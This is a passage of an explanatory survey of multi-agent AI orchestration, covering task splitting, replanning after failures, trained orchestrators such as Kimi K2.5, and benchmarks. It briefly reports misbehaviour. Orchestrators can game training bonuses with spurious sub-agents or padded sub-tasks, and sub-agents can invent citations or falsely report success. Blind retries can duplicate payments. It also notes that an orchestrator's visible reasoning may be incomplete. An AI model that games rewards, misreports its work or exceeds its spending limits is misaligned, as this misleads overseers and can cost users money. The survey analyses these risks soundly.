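MAKER's developers also tried a version in which agents split the task themselves. Some agents propose ways to divide a problem into two simpler ones, along with a rule for combining the results. Other agents vote on these proposals, and the first proposal to get k votes wins. The system then divides each part in the same way until it reaches a depth limit or nothing is left to split. Agents also vote on the answers to the smallest parts and on each combined result.

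With GPT-4.1 mini, this version's accuracy on multiplication problems rose as k increased, reaching 100% for two five-digit numbers and 95% for six-digit numbers. The agents found the steps themselves, but each problem still had only one correct answer.

Because the system in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses voting, it divides a task into units that can be checked independently and for which several agents will produce comparable answers. In the conference example, looking up a hall's number of seats in its brochure is a suitable unit. Three good invitations will never match word for word, so writing one is unsuitable, although agents could vote on which of the three to send.

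Other work focuses on finding the steps. *TaReD* (2026) describes an agent that splits a goal while it discovers which tools it has. For example, if the agent were asked to read a deadline in an email and add it to a to-do list, it would create a sub-task for each part and record that the second needs the date from the first. It would fill in the details of each tool call only when that sub-task was ready to run. *MetaDecomp* (2026) instead builds the split from a memory of successful runs on related tasks and revises it during the work.

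Voting on how to split a task, like voting on a single move, can fail when most agents make the same mistake. If most agents planning the conference forget that someone has to read the cancellation clause before the lecturer signs, they will probably choose a plan without that step. The agents that carry out the plan could then complete every step correctly and still leave her with a bad contract.

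## Orchestrators that split a task again when a step fails

Besides forgetting a step, an orchestrator can plan one that turns out to be too hard, or one that needs a tool that later stops working. These problems did not arise in MAKER, because its developers fixed the steps in advance and only the positions of the disks changed during the run. In less predictable tasks, an orchestrator has to notice that a step has failed and decide what to do next. Most developers have handled both with written rules and prompts for general-purpose language models.

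### Splitting a step only after it fails

Prasad, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *ADaPT*, described an early method of this kind. An executor, which is a language model that can act, attempts the task. A planner, also a language model, splits the task only if the executor fails. A short program called the controller connects the two:

1. The controller gives the whole task to the executor.
2. The executor works until it reports "task completed" or "task failed", or reaches a limit on the number of actions.
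3. If the executor fails, the planner writes a short plan, usually with three to five sub-tasks. It joins them with AND if all of them must succeed in order, or with OR if one success is enough.
4. The controller starts again at step 1 with each sub-task.
5. At a maximum depth, the controller stops splitting and accepts the failure.

One of the test tasks was to put a clean mug on a desk in a text game set in a house. If the executor fails at the whole task, the planner might split it into "find a mug AND clean it AND put it on the desk". If the executor then can't find a mug, the planner splits only that sub-task, into "look on the countertop OR look in the cabinet". Nobody can know beforehand whether finding the mug will be easy, so a plan written at the start may contain too little detail or the wrong detail.

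Prasad and colleagues compared success rates on household tasks, online shopping and crafting items from recipes, using GPT-3.5:

| Method | Household | Shopping | Crafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executor alone | 43.3% | 32% | 19% |
| Fixed plan | 43.3% | 17% | 27% |
| Several attempts at the whole task | 47.8% | 30% | 15% |
| Several attempts, with written feedback after each | 57.5% | 35% | 32% |
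| ADaPT | 71.6% | 44% | 52% |

ADaPT beat the fixed plan by 25 to 28 percentage points. On the shopping tasks, the fixed plan did much worse than no plan. Retrying alone helped a little with the household tasks but not with the others.

ADaPT made about as many model calls as the two methods that make repeated attempts, so extra computation doesn't explain its lead over them. The fixed plan often made fewer calls because it couldn't continue after a failed step. Some of ADaPT's lead over the fixed plan may therefore come from making more calls.

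Repeated splitting can require many executor runs and planner calls. If the executor fails at a task and at all five of its sub-tasks, and each sub-task is split into five more, the controller makes 31 executor runs (1 + 5 + 25) and 6 planner calls. But ADaPT mostly split tasks only as far as necessary. When it succeeded, it used an average of 1.9 levels for recipes with two levels and 2.8 for recipes with three.

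The method relies on the executor to report whether it succeeded. These reports closely matched the true results in the three test environments, which give clear feedback after each action. Prasad and colleagues warn that language models can be worse at judging their own work in other settings. If an executor looks up the wrong hall and reports "task completed", the controller will not split the task.

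### Counting steps without progress

An agent can also fail without reporting it, for example by searching the same website over and over. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft system that checks for such failures. Its orchestrator directs four other agents, which browse the web, read files, write code and run it. The orchestrator keeps two written records called ledgers.

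The task ledger holds the plan and what the orchestrator knows: facts it has, facts to look up, facts to work out, and educated guesses. The progress ledger holds its answers to five questions, which it asks before every step:

- Is the task complete?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is the team making progress?
- Which agent should act next?
- What should that agent do?

If the team is repeating itself or making no progress, the orchestrator adds one to a counter. Once the counter goes above 2, the orchestrator stops and considers what went wrong and what the team has learned. It then updates the task ledger, rewrites the plan, clears every agent's working memory and starts again. Clearing the memory removes misleading reasoning but also any finding the orchestrator didn't record in the ledger.

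The threshold involves the same trade-off as Parker's time limits for robots, between interrupting slow agents and waiting for stuck ones.

To test the ledgers, Fourney and colleagues replaced the orchestrator with a simpler one that only chose which agent should act next. Performance fell by 31% on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and calculations. This must be a relative figure, because the system using GPT-4o answered only about a third of GAIA's test questions, and a drop of 31 percentage points would have left almost none. The simpler orchestrator also had no plan and gave no explicit instructions, so the test doesn't show how much the stall counter or the rewritten plan contributed. Removing any one of the other agents reduced performance by 21% to 39%.

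Fourney and colleagues suspected that their system's overhead helped on long tasks and caused errors on short ones. Their results on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, fit this. The GPT-4o version scored 69.9% on easy tasks, where the best rival scored 81%, and 16.9% on hard tasks, where the best rival scored 13.3%. On GAIA, however, the stronger version of their system beat the best rival only on the easiest questions.

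### What has changed since

Both systems are now outdated, mainly because models have improved so much. Magentic-One's best score on GAIA's test questions was 38%. *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported 49.1% for a simple single agent using Gemini 3 Flash, although on a different set of GAIA questions.

Their own system reached 80.0% with the same model. Its orchestrator creates sub-agents as needed instead of directing a fixed team. For each one, it chooses an instruction, background information, a set of tools and a model. The sub-agent returns its results and any error messages, so after a failure the orchestrator can fix only the apparent cause, such as a missing file or a model that is too weak.

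This flexibility didn't always help. With DeepSeek V3.2, the system fixed 76% of the software faults in one test on the first attempt, compared with 84% for a minimal coding agent working alone. The test compared complete systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of replanning.

The orchestrator in *E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) plans even less in advance. It learns from experience how to split work, and it sets one intermediate goal at a time. It splits that goal into sub-tasks, runs the independent ones in parallel, and uses the results to choose the next goal. For the conference, it could settle the venue first and plan the invitations only once it knew the date. According to Liu and colleagues, Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Kimi K2.5 now offer some form of adaptive orchestration, but most orchestrators still rely on hand-written rules and prompts.

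### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a commercial product built this way. A lead agent plans the research and saves the plan outside its working memory, because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. It typically starts three to five sub-agents, which search in parallel. When they report back, the lead agent either answers or starts more research. A separate agent adds the citations at the end.

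Early versions started as many as 50 sub-agents for simple questions, so Anthropic wrote rules about effort into the lead agent's prompt:

| Type of question | Agents | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fact | 1 | 3–10 |
| Direct comparison | 2–4 sub-agents | 10–15 each |
| Complex research | More than 10 sub-agents | Depends on the division of work |

Under these fixed rules, the lead agent judges which type of question it has, and that type determines the amount of effort.

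Each sub-agent receives an objective, a format for its answer, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of its task. Anthropic at first allowed short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". In one case, a sub-agent investigated the 2021 car industry chip crisis while two others both researched 2025 supply chains. Sub-agents can also save long results as files and send the lead agent only a reference to them, which avoids errors from summarising the same material repeatedly.

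When something fails, the system resumes from a checkpoint, a saved record of the work so far. Ordinary code handles the checkpoints and simple retries. The system also notifies the agent when a tool is failing and lets it find another way. Anthropic found that this "works surprisingly well" but gives no recovery rate.

In Anthropic's internal evaluation of its own system, Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. The company reported this relative gain without the underlying scores. One of the tasks was to list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, which splits easily into independent searches.

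The system used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, compared with about 4 times for a single agent. If those averages apply to the tasks in the evaluation, the system used 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent for 1.9 times the performance, or about twice as many tokens per unit of performance. In a separate analysis of a web-browsing benchmark, Anthropic found that the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The system's advantage may therefore come largely from using more tokens. Switching to a newer model improved performance more than doubling the old model's token budget did.

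The lead agent waits for all its current sub-agents to finish before it continues, so one slow search can hold up everything, and the lead agent can't redirect a sub-agent that has gone wrong. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* advises developers to start with a single agent. Anthropic has seen teams with separate agents for planning, execution and review lose information at every hand-over and use more tokens on coordination than on the task.

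### The dispute over parallel coding agents

Walden Yan of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argued against multi-agent teams in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025), published the day before Anthropic described its research system. He gave the example of copying the game Flappy Bird, with one sub-agent building the background and another building the bird. The first misunderstands and makes scenery in the style of Super Mario, while the second makes a bird that moves in the wrong way. A final agent then has to combine two parts that don't fit.

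Giving both sub-agents the full task and its history reduces misunderstandings but doesn't remove the conflict, because each still has to choose colours, sizes and a visual style without seeing the other's choices. Yan argued that every action contains small decisions that nobody wrote down, and that parallel agents make them inconsistently. He recommended a single agent that works through the task in order, with a second model to summarise the history if it gets too long.

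Anthropic's account partly answers this objection. Sub-agents that only read sources can't make incompatible changes, and the lead agent can compare their findings before it writes anything. Anthropic agreed with Yan about coding. It thought coding tasks had fewer parts that agents could do in parallel, and that agents were still poor at coordinating as they worked.

Yan (2026) revised his position ten months later in *Multi-Agents*. He now favours teams in which only one agent writes and the others advise. For example, Cognition has a second agent review Devin's code. The company reports that this reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes, about 58% of them severe. The reviewer works best when it has not seen the coding agent's history, which is an exception to Yan's earlier rule about sharing everything. Without that history, it has less to distract it and can question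 a bad instruction that the coding agent followed.

Devin can also manage copies of itself on larger jobs. According to Yan, the managers tended to give overly detailed instructions about code they barely knew, and wrongly assumed that the copies could see what the managers saw. He still sees little practical use of large groups of agents that all write at once. Such groups have produced impressive demonstrations, including a web browser and a C compiler, but it was easy to check whether those worked.

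### A data source goes offline

Suppose the lecturer's assistant asks a sub-agent to list every hall in the city that seats 120 people and is free on 12 May. The city's booking database covers 40 halls, but it stops responding after the sub-agent has checked 24 of them.

With a fixed plan, the assistant would either stop here or choose from the 24 halls as if they were all 40. An adaptive assistant would first save the 24 results and the error message, so that nobody has to repeat the work. It could then respond in four ways:

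| Response | When it helps | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Blind retry: send the same request again | The outage is short | The outage is long, or the request has already taken effect |
| New delegatee: give the remaining 16 halls to another sub-agent | The database has blocked the first sub-agent, or the other one has different access | Both depend on the same database |
| New split: check some halls on their own websites and email the owners of the rest | The information exists elsewhere | The other sources are out of date or the owners don't reply |
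| Escalation: ask the lecturer | She can phone the booking office, or decide that 24 halls are enough | She is busy, or the assistant asks her about every small error |

Suppose a complete list is worth 200 euros. The new split costs 40 euros and succeeds with probability 0.9, so it is worth 180 − 40 = 140 euros. If the lecturer phones the booking office instead, the call takes 70 euros of her time and succeeds with probability 0.95, so it is worth 190 − 70 = 120 euros. A new sub-agent would cost 30 euros to brief and would run into the same database failure.

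A retry costs only 1 euro, including the delay. If it works, the sub-agent can finish the list at almost no further cost, which is worth 60 euros more than the new split. Suppose half of all outages are short and a retry succeeds 80% of the time during a short one, but never during a long one. Each failed retry makes a long outage more likely:

| Retry | Chance of success | Expected gain, before the cost of 1 euro |
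|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 24 euros |
| Second | 13% | 8 euros |
| Third | 3% | 1.80 euros |
| Fourth | 0.6% | 0.40 euros |

The assistant should therefore retry three times and then split the remaining work. A fixed limit of three retries gives the same result as calculating the limit during the task, so the assistant only needs to adapt when it looks for a new route afterwards.

That route might mean checking the websites of ten halls and emailing the owners of six others. If two owners haven't answered by the next day, the assistant should ask the lecturer whether 38 halls are enough, because she decides how complete the list has to be.

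ADaPT would make the new split once the executor reported failure. Magentic-One would rewrite its plan after its counter passed 2, but it would have to copy the 24 results into the task ledger before clearing its agents' memories. If another sub-agent is using the same database to compare prices, the assistant should also warn that sub-agent about the outage. Yan says nobody has solved the problem of this kind of communication, in which one sub-agent's discovery changes another's work.

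Retrying is much riskier when the request changes something. If a sub-agent pays a deposit and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, a blind retry may make the payment twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with two small open models on 12 office tasks, such as renewing a subscription or transferring money. Without faults, the models completed 83.5% of runs. When the confirmation was lost, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Blind retries duplicated an action in 53.3% of all runs.

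One remedy is to attach a unique label to each request, so the receiving system can recognise a repeat and ignore it. With labels, the models recovered in all subscription renewals and money transfers, up from 40% and 65% respectively with blind retries. But only three of the 12 services recognised the labels, and the overall improvement of about 11 percentage points was not statistically significant. Where the service can't recognise a repeat, the assistant should check whether the deposit has arrived before paying again, and ask the lecturer if it can't find out.

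### Tests that break tools on purpose

Engineers at Netflix popularised the practice of deliberately causing failures in working computer systems to see whether they recover. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies this to AI agents, and *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) applies it to the messages between agents. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) includes cases like the database example, where a tool works early in the task and then fails.

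In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) made functions unavailable partway through planning tasks while keeping each task solvable. A perfect agent would have done equally well with and without the failures, but the language models they tested struggled to form and carry out backup plans.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, separated four kinds of failure in a benchmark of 400 tasks. A failure could be temporary or permanent, and it could produce an error message or silently return a wrong answer, such as a negative number of items in stock. The success rates of two models show how much the kind of failure matters:

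| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 77.0% | 71.3% |
| Error message, temporary | 49.0% | 59.8% |
| Error message, permanent | 27.0% | 30.0% |
| Wrong answer, temporary | 5.8% | 6.8% |
| Wrong answer, permanent | 6.0% | 9.0% |

An agent can recover from a temporary error by retrying, and DeepSeek V4 Pro lost less than 2 percentage points when errors were temporary. After a permanent error, the agent has to switch to another tool if one exists, or stop properly if none does. Claude recovered from 27.7% of the permanent errors it encountered and Gemini from 33.5%.

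Even these low rates are better than those of a fixed plan that always uses the same tool, which would recover from none of the permanent errors that require switching tools. A fixed rule with a backup, such as "if the database fails three times, use the halls' own websites", would be a stronger baseline. It should work well whenever somebody has foreseen the failure and the tool returns an error message.

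A silent failure triggers neither rule. If the city's database had shown every hall as free instead of going offline, the sub-agent would probably have reported a complete list. Zhu and colleagues found that models accepted false data like this too readily. Larger models handled failures better, but this ability improved 3.66 times more slowly with size than performance on ordinary tasks.

When a tool permanently returned wrong answers, a prompt that told the models to expect failures raised Claude's success rate from 6.0% to 25.3% and Gemini's from 9.0% to 34.0%. With no failures, the same prompt lowered Claude's success rate by only 0.8 percentage points and Gemini's by only 2.5.

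## Orchestrators trained to split and assign work

In June 2025, an employee of the Chinese company Moonshot AI was trying to make its model, Kimi, collect stock market information every day. According to Moonshot's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, she had reached the hundredth line of if-else conditions when she realised that she was writing a multi-agent system by hand. Moonshot trained a model to decide how to split work and replan after a failure, instead of writing rules for these decisions.

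*Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes the resulting model, which has about a trillion parameters and creates and directs its own sub-agents. Moonshot calls the team of agents an Agent Swarm. It released the model in January 2026 with open weights, so anyone can download it.

### Training only the orchestrator

Moonshot used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score called a reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat the choices that scored well. A round of training works roughly like this:

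1. The orchestrator receives a task. It can search the web, browse and run code itself, or it can use two extra tools. One creates a sub-agent with a name and a written role, and the other gives that sub-agent a task.
2. The sub-agents work in parallel, each with its own memory. Each returns a single message to the orchestrator, which combines the results or delegates more work.
3. The training system scores the attempt, mainly on whether the final result is right.
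4. The system compares several attempts at the same task. If four attempts score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so the choices in the first two become more likely and those in the other two less likely.

Step 4 changes only the orchestrator. The sub-agents are frozen, meaning they run on saved earlier versions of the model that training doesn't alter. Suppose three sub-agents look for conference halls and the final recommendation is wrong. The score alone doesn't show whether the orchestrator split the work badly or one sub-agent misread a website. If training changed all four agents, it could penalize the two sub-agents that had done good work. The orchestrator would also have to learn to manage sub-agents whose behaviour kept changing.

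When the sub-agents are frozen, the orchestrator learns to use them as they are, faults included, much as it would use a search engine. It can still lose reward for a sub-agent's mistake, but this matters less over many attempts. Moonshot started with small sub-agents to save computation and later switched to larger ones.

The training tasks were synthetic. Some required searching many independent sources, and others required following several lines of reasoning before combining them. Moonshot also included tasks with long documents and bulk downloads. None of the prompts told the model to work in parallel, but a single agent would have had trouble finishing within the limits on steps and tool calls.

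### Temporary bonuses

An orchestrator that has never delegated will usually do it badly at first, so it may learn to do everything alone before it has had enough practice. Moonshot calls this serial collapse. To prevent it, the reward includes a bonus for creating sub-agents:

reward = task success + λ1 × parallel bonus + λ2 × finish rate

The parallel bonus alone would encourage the orchestrator to create many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The finish rate is meant to discourage this by rewarding completed sub-tasks. The weights λ1 and λ2 fall to zero during training, so the final reward depends only on task success.

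In an example with invented numbers, both weights start at 0.2, and any attempt with several sub-agents earns a parallel bonus of 1 before weighting. The orchestrator succeeds at 60% of tasks alone and at 50% when it delegates sensibly, so without bonuses it would learn to work alone. With them, sensible delegation in which every sub-agent finishes earns an average reward of 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.9, compared with 0.6 for working alone. Suppose the orchestrator creates 50 sub-agents with vague tasks, only 10 finish, and success drops to 40%. The average reward is then 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 × 10/50 = 0.64. Once practice raises the success rate of sensible delegation to 80%, it earns more than working alone even without bonuses.

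The finish rate is an imperfect safeguard because sub-agents can finish useless sub-tasks. For example, fifty sub-agents could each look up today's date, and all of them would finish. While the bonuses last, only the task score discourages such padding, which is a good reason to remove the bonuses later.

### Critical steps

Moonshot also needed a way to measure how long a team takes. Counting every agent's steps would make parallel work look as slow as sequential work, so it counts critical steps, which include only the slowest sub-agent in each stage:

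critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest sub-agent)

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to assign work to three sub-agents, which then take 4, 6 and 10 steps in parallel. This stage counts as 1 + 10 = 11 critical steps, although the orchestrator and sub-agents take 21 steps in total. If the orchestrator then takes another step to assign parallel follow-up work of 3 and 5 steps, the second stage adds 1 + 5 = 6 critical steps, for a total of 17.

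Splitting the 10-step job equally between two sub-agents would reduce the first stage from 11 critical steps to 7, because the slowest sub-agent would then take 6 steps. Splitting the 4-step job would save no critical steps. Moonshot limits critical steps during training, which encourages the orchestrator to balance the work and to keep delegating after the bonuses have disappeared.

Critical steps measure delay but not computing cost. If an orchestrator used one step to start 100 parallel sub-agents that took 10 steps each, that would count as 11 critical steps, although the system would run 1,001 steps in total. Moonshot's general training also rewards the model for using fewer tokens, which may limit such waste.

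### Gains in accuracy and speed

Moonshot compared the swarm with the same model working alone on three sets of tasks:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Agent Swarm | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp: finding obscure facts on the web | 60.6% | 78.4% | 17.8 |
| WideSearch: collecting many facts from different sources | 72.7% | 79.0% | 6.3 |
| Moonshot's own benchmark of very large tasks | 41.6% | 58.3% | 16.7 |

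Moonshot designed the third benchmark to reward parallel work. Its tasks include reading more than 100 documents and writing texts of over 100,000 words.

Most of the gain on BrowseComp may come from extra memory. The single agent failed automatically if its record of the task grew beyond 256,000 tokens, while each sub-agent started with an empty record and returned only its findings. When Moonshot let the single agent delete its history whenever it grew too long, its score rose to 74.9%, 3.5 points below the swarm's. That was about four fifths of the swarm's gain, without any delegation.

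The swarm could also do far more work. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take only 15 steps, but each sub-agent could take 100, so ten sub-agents could make a thousand tool calls. *Agent Swarm Capabilities* gives very different BrowseComp scores, 15.9% for a single agent and 33.3% for the swarm, and doesn't explain the difference.

The speed-up is easier to attribute to parallel work. On WideSearch, the swarm reached the same accuracy 3 to 4.5 times as fast as the single agent. The advantage grew with the target score, because a more complete answer requires more searches and the swarm can run many of them at once. As the target rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's running time roughly quadrupled, from 1.8 to over 7 times a reference time, while the swarm's stayed between 0.6 and 1.6 times.

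Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* announcement also claims that the swarm cut running time by 80% in internal tests and can use up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 tool calls. In one demonstration, sub-agents each analysed part of a 24-hour recording of a video game, and the orchestrator combined their findings into a web page.

Moonshot didn't disclose the weights of the two bonuses, how quickly they fell to zero, or how many training tasks it used. It also didn't test training without one of the bonuses, or how well the same model would coordinate sub-agents without this training. Accuracy and parallelism both rose during training, but that doesn't show which part of the method was responsible. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) concludes that other researchers couldn't reproduce the training from the public information. The survey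 also describes the parallel bonus as a reward for speed, whereas Moonshot describes it as a reward for creating sub-agents.

### Later Kimi models

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 and raised the limits to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 tool calls. The claimed speed-up over a single agent is still 4.5 times, even though the maximum number of sub-agents tripled, but the higher limits may allow larger jobs. K2.6 can also reassign work when a sub-agent fails or stalls, but Moonshot hasn't disclosed how its training differed from K2.5's. A swarm task uses several times as much of a customer's credit as an ordinary agent task.

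Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) introduced a model with 2.8 trillion parameters in July, so the K2.5 results are at least two releases old.

### Imitation and comparison

An orchestrator can also learn by copying good examples. In AORCHESTRA, the orchestrator can only delegate or give a final answer, so its decisions are easy to record and imitate. Ruan and colleagues trained the orchestrator on records of expert orchestration and raised its accuracy on GAIA by 11.5 percentage points.

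They also tried improving the orchestrator's prompt without changing the model. After each round of tasks, another model analyzed the records, including success and cost, and suggested edits to the orchestrator's instructions. This raised accuracy by 3 points and cut the average cost by 18.5%.

Ordinary text contains few examples of good delegation, so Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026) produced their own for *SearchSwarm*. They wrote detailed rules for an orchestrator and its sub-agents, had models follow the rules on questions from two open datasets (RedSearcher and OpenSeeker), and trained a smaller model on the successful runs.

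One rule required the orchestrator's brief to each sub-agent to explain why the sub-task mattered, what was already known, what was still uncertain and which approaches had failed. Another required sub-agents to cite a web address for every important conclusion, because the orchestrator receives only their final reports and couldn't otherwise tell a sound finding from an invented one.

Some of the training runs paired a strong orchestrator with weaker sub-agents. The sub-agents' unreliable reports forced the orchestrator to check more carefully, which made these runs better examples. Lan and colleagues discarded runs with wrong final answers, repeated identical tool calls or invented citations.

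Training raised the model's BrowseComp score from 43.4% to 68.1%. The first figure is for a single agent that couldn't clear its memory, so this comparison has the same problem as Moonshot's. The final score was only 0.2 points above the previous best for a model of its size.

E3-ORCH uses reinforcement learning with frozen sub-agents, as Moonshot did, but it scores individual decisions as well as whole attempts. During training, the system returns to an earlier point in a task, makes a different decision, and runs the rest of the task again. For example, it could go back to the point where the assistant had found a hall and compare inviting the speakers first with booking the hotel first. Everything before that point is identical, so a consistent difference in results must come from the decision or what followed from it.

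Liu and colleagues reward decisions for success, low cost, and plans that are complete enough to run. The success reward also depends on how much evidence there is. If n runs followed a decision and k of them succeeded, it is

1 − B(k + 1, 2n − k + 2) / B(k + 1, n − k + 1)

where B is the beta function. This is the probability that the decision's true success rate is higher than that of an imaginary decision that failed in all n runs. A decision that succeeded in its only run gets 0.83, while one that succeeded in all four of its runs gets 0.996. A decision that never succeeded gets 0.5. A single lucky run therefore counts for less than repeated success.

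The methods differ in what the orchestrator learns from:

| System | How the orchestrator learns | Training material |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Trial and error, with a reward for each whole attempt | Synthetic search, reading and download tasks |
| AORCHESTRA | Imitation, or edits to its prompt | Expert examples, or records of its own runs |
| SearchSwarm | Imitation | Successful runs on questions from two open datasets |
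| E3-ORCH | Trial and error, with rewards for each decision | Its own runs on tasks with known answers |

E3-ORCH beat the strongest competing method on each of seven benchmarks by 0.7 to 3.8 points. Its ratio of performance to cost was also better by a factor of 1.16 to 1.59, and it could work with sub-agents it had not been trained with.

### Comparing orchestrators

The developers of these systems each used their own set-up, so it is hard to tell how well their orchestrators delegate. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, August 2026) gave ten models the same orchestration job. The benchmark has 400 samples of eight kinds of task, including downloading files, finding the cause of a computer failure, reviewing research papers and writing long surveys.

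The orchestrators were not allowed to use tools or solve the tasks themselves, and the researchers hid part of each task's material from them. They had to create sub-agents, choose a model for each from a shared pool of weaker models, and combine the results. The researchers also tested the pool models working alone. These are some of the average scores:

| Model | As orchestrator | Alone |
|---|---|---|
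| GPT-5.4 | 50.49 | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.51 | Not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.05 | 23.76 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.81 | Not tested |
| Qwen3-30B | 25.15 | Not tested |
| GPT-5 mini | Not tested | 24.41 |

GPT-5.4 had the highest average, 50.49, and came first on six of the eight tasks. Its average was about twice that of the best pool model working alone, but this doesn't show that a strong model gains by delegating, because GPT-5.4 might have scored higher if it had done the tasks itself.

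Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only model with a score in both columns. It scored 9.3 points higher on average as an orchestrator, although it did worse on downloads and on finding the causes of failures. Even this isn't a clean comparison, because as an orchestrator it could give work to GPT-5 mini and other models in the pool.

Kimi K2.5 came ninth of the ten, despite its training in running swarms, though it had the second-best scores for finding the causes of failures and for a treasure hunt. Moonshot had trained it to direct copies of Kimi and to use tools itself when that was better, and it could do neither here. Its low average suggests that learned delegation may not transfer well to a different team, but it could also reflect weaker general ability.

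Gao and colleagues had a language model grade how well orchestrators split tasks, assigned them and combined the results. Orchestrators were weakest overall at combining results, especially in long surveys and wide web searches. This is a problem for very large swarms, since each additional sub-agent produces another report that the orchestrator has to reconcile with the others. Kimi's training reward measures this skill only through the final result.

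Running more agents at once didn't reliably save more time. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once on average, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. Adding another sub-agent doesn't help if several are repeating each other's work or waiting for one slow result. Higher spending also didn't consistently improve results on five of the eight tasks.

### Learned and written rules

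Training is most useful when nobody can predict how a task should be split. In a research task, the first search may turn up two promising leads or twenty, and a written rule that always creates five sub-agents would be wrong either way. But many tasks that suit a swarm have an obvious division, such as Moonshot's example of finding the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube niches. The rule "one sub-agent per niche" would split that task as well as a trained orchestrator would.

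The measured benefit of training is also smaller than the gains from delegation might suggest. Moonshot compared a trained swarm with a single agent, so its results combine the effects of training, parallel work and additional memory. Ruan and colleagues compared the orchestrator before and after training, so their gain of 11.5 points is better evidence of what training adds. Liu and colleagues' method beat the strongest competing method by at most 3.8 points, which suggests that other good methods already achieve much of what their training does.

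A learned rule is harder to inspect and correct than one written in a prompt. If Anthropic's research system starts 50 sub-agents for a simple question, a developer can read the part of the prompt about effort and change it. If Kimi does this, the cause is somewhere in its trillion parameters, so the developer can either add an instruction and test whether the model follows it, or retrain the model. Both take longer, and retraining may also change other behavior.

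Kimi K2.6 shows users the orchestrator's reasoning, the tasks it assigns and the websites its sub-agents visit. Users can therefore see which agent did what, though few will read through 4,000 tool calls. They will find it harder to establish why the orchestrator created 40 sub-agents instead of 4, because the reasoning they see may not be the full explanation.

An orchestrator also learns only what its reward measures. The rewards for Kimi K2.5 and E3-ORCH cover results, sub-tasks, plans and costs, but not whether a sub-agent received more access than it needed. A limit such as "no sub-agent may spend more than 500 euros" should therefore stay in ordinary code that the orchestrator can't change.

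An orchestrator can also learn through changes to its prompt. Ruan and colleagues' edited prompt is plain text, so a developer can read and reverse every change. Gao and colleagues' SwarmExp turns records of earlier runs into written advice on how to split work and on the strengths of each available model. Adding this advice to the orchestrator's prompt improved results on several tasks. The advice can be wrong, but a person can find and delete the mistakes.

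Whether training pays also depends on how often the orchestrator will be used. Suppose training costs 60,000 euros, including tests, and raises the success rate by 3 percentage points on tasks worth 50 euros each. That gains an average of 1.50 euros per task, so training pays for itself after 40,000 tasks if the trained orchestrator costs no more to run. A company that handles thousands of research requests a day could reach that within weeks, but a lecturer who organises one conference a year would be better off with a written rule.

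## The Google DeepMind proposal for adaptive delegation

Most of the orchestrators described so far directed sub-agents their developers had supplied. An assistant that hires agents from other companies has a harder job, because it must find out what they can do, agree on terms and check their work. Those agents may also pass parts of the work to others. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev and colleagues propose a framework for this situation. They argue that current systems delegate by simple heuristics and so cope badly with changes and unexpected failures. In their framework, the delegator keeps revising its decisions during the work.

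The paper proposes a design and reports no experiment. As an invented example of how the design would work, suppose the lecturer asks her assistant to arrange travel for twelve conference speakers on a budget of 6,000 euros.

### Splitting until each part has a check

Tomašev and colleagues call their main rule contract-first decomposition. A delegator may hand over a task only if it has a precise way to verify the outcome. If the outcome is too subjective, expensive or complex to check, the delegator keeps splitting the task until somebody can check the outcome of each part.

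"Arrange good travel" fails this test. The assistant could split it into four parts for each speaker:

- find out the speaker's dates and needs;
- find a route that costs at most 500 euros and arrives by 18:00 on the day before the conference;
- book that route in the name on the speaker's passport;
- reserve a hotel room within a kilometre of the hall.

The assistant can check the name, price, time and distance itself. Comfort is a matter of taste, so the assistant could ask each speaker to approve the route before anyone pays.

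A delegator may draft several ways of splitting the task and collect estimates of the success rate, cost and duration of each. It keeps the rejected plans in case circumstances change. If the assistant chooses trains for the nearer speakers and a rail strike follows, it can return to the plan that used flights. The delegator also marks the parts that need a person, such as a visa application that the university's travel office must handle. People usually work more slowly than software, so these parts can delay everything that depends on them.

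The final specification defines the expected result, the delegatee's role, the resources it may use, how often it must report, and which certificates it needs to prove its ability.

### Bids and negotiation

The assistant could look for delegatees in a central register of agents and their past work, but Tomašev and colleagues doubt that one register could serve very many agents. They prefer markets in which agents or people bid for tasks, as in the Contract Net. Their sample bid gives a price of 5 dollars in digital currency, an estimated duration of 300 seconds, a privacy guarantee, a deposit of 50 cents and an expiry date.

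Agents built on language models, unlike the computers in the Contract Net, can discuss the task before either side commits. A booking agent might ask whether one speaker could arrive at 19:00, because the later train would save 120 euros. The assistant can then relax the deadline for that speaker or look for another bid.

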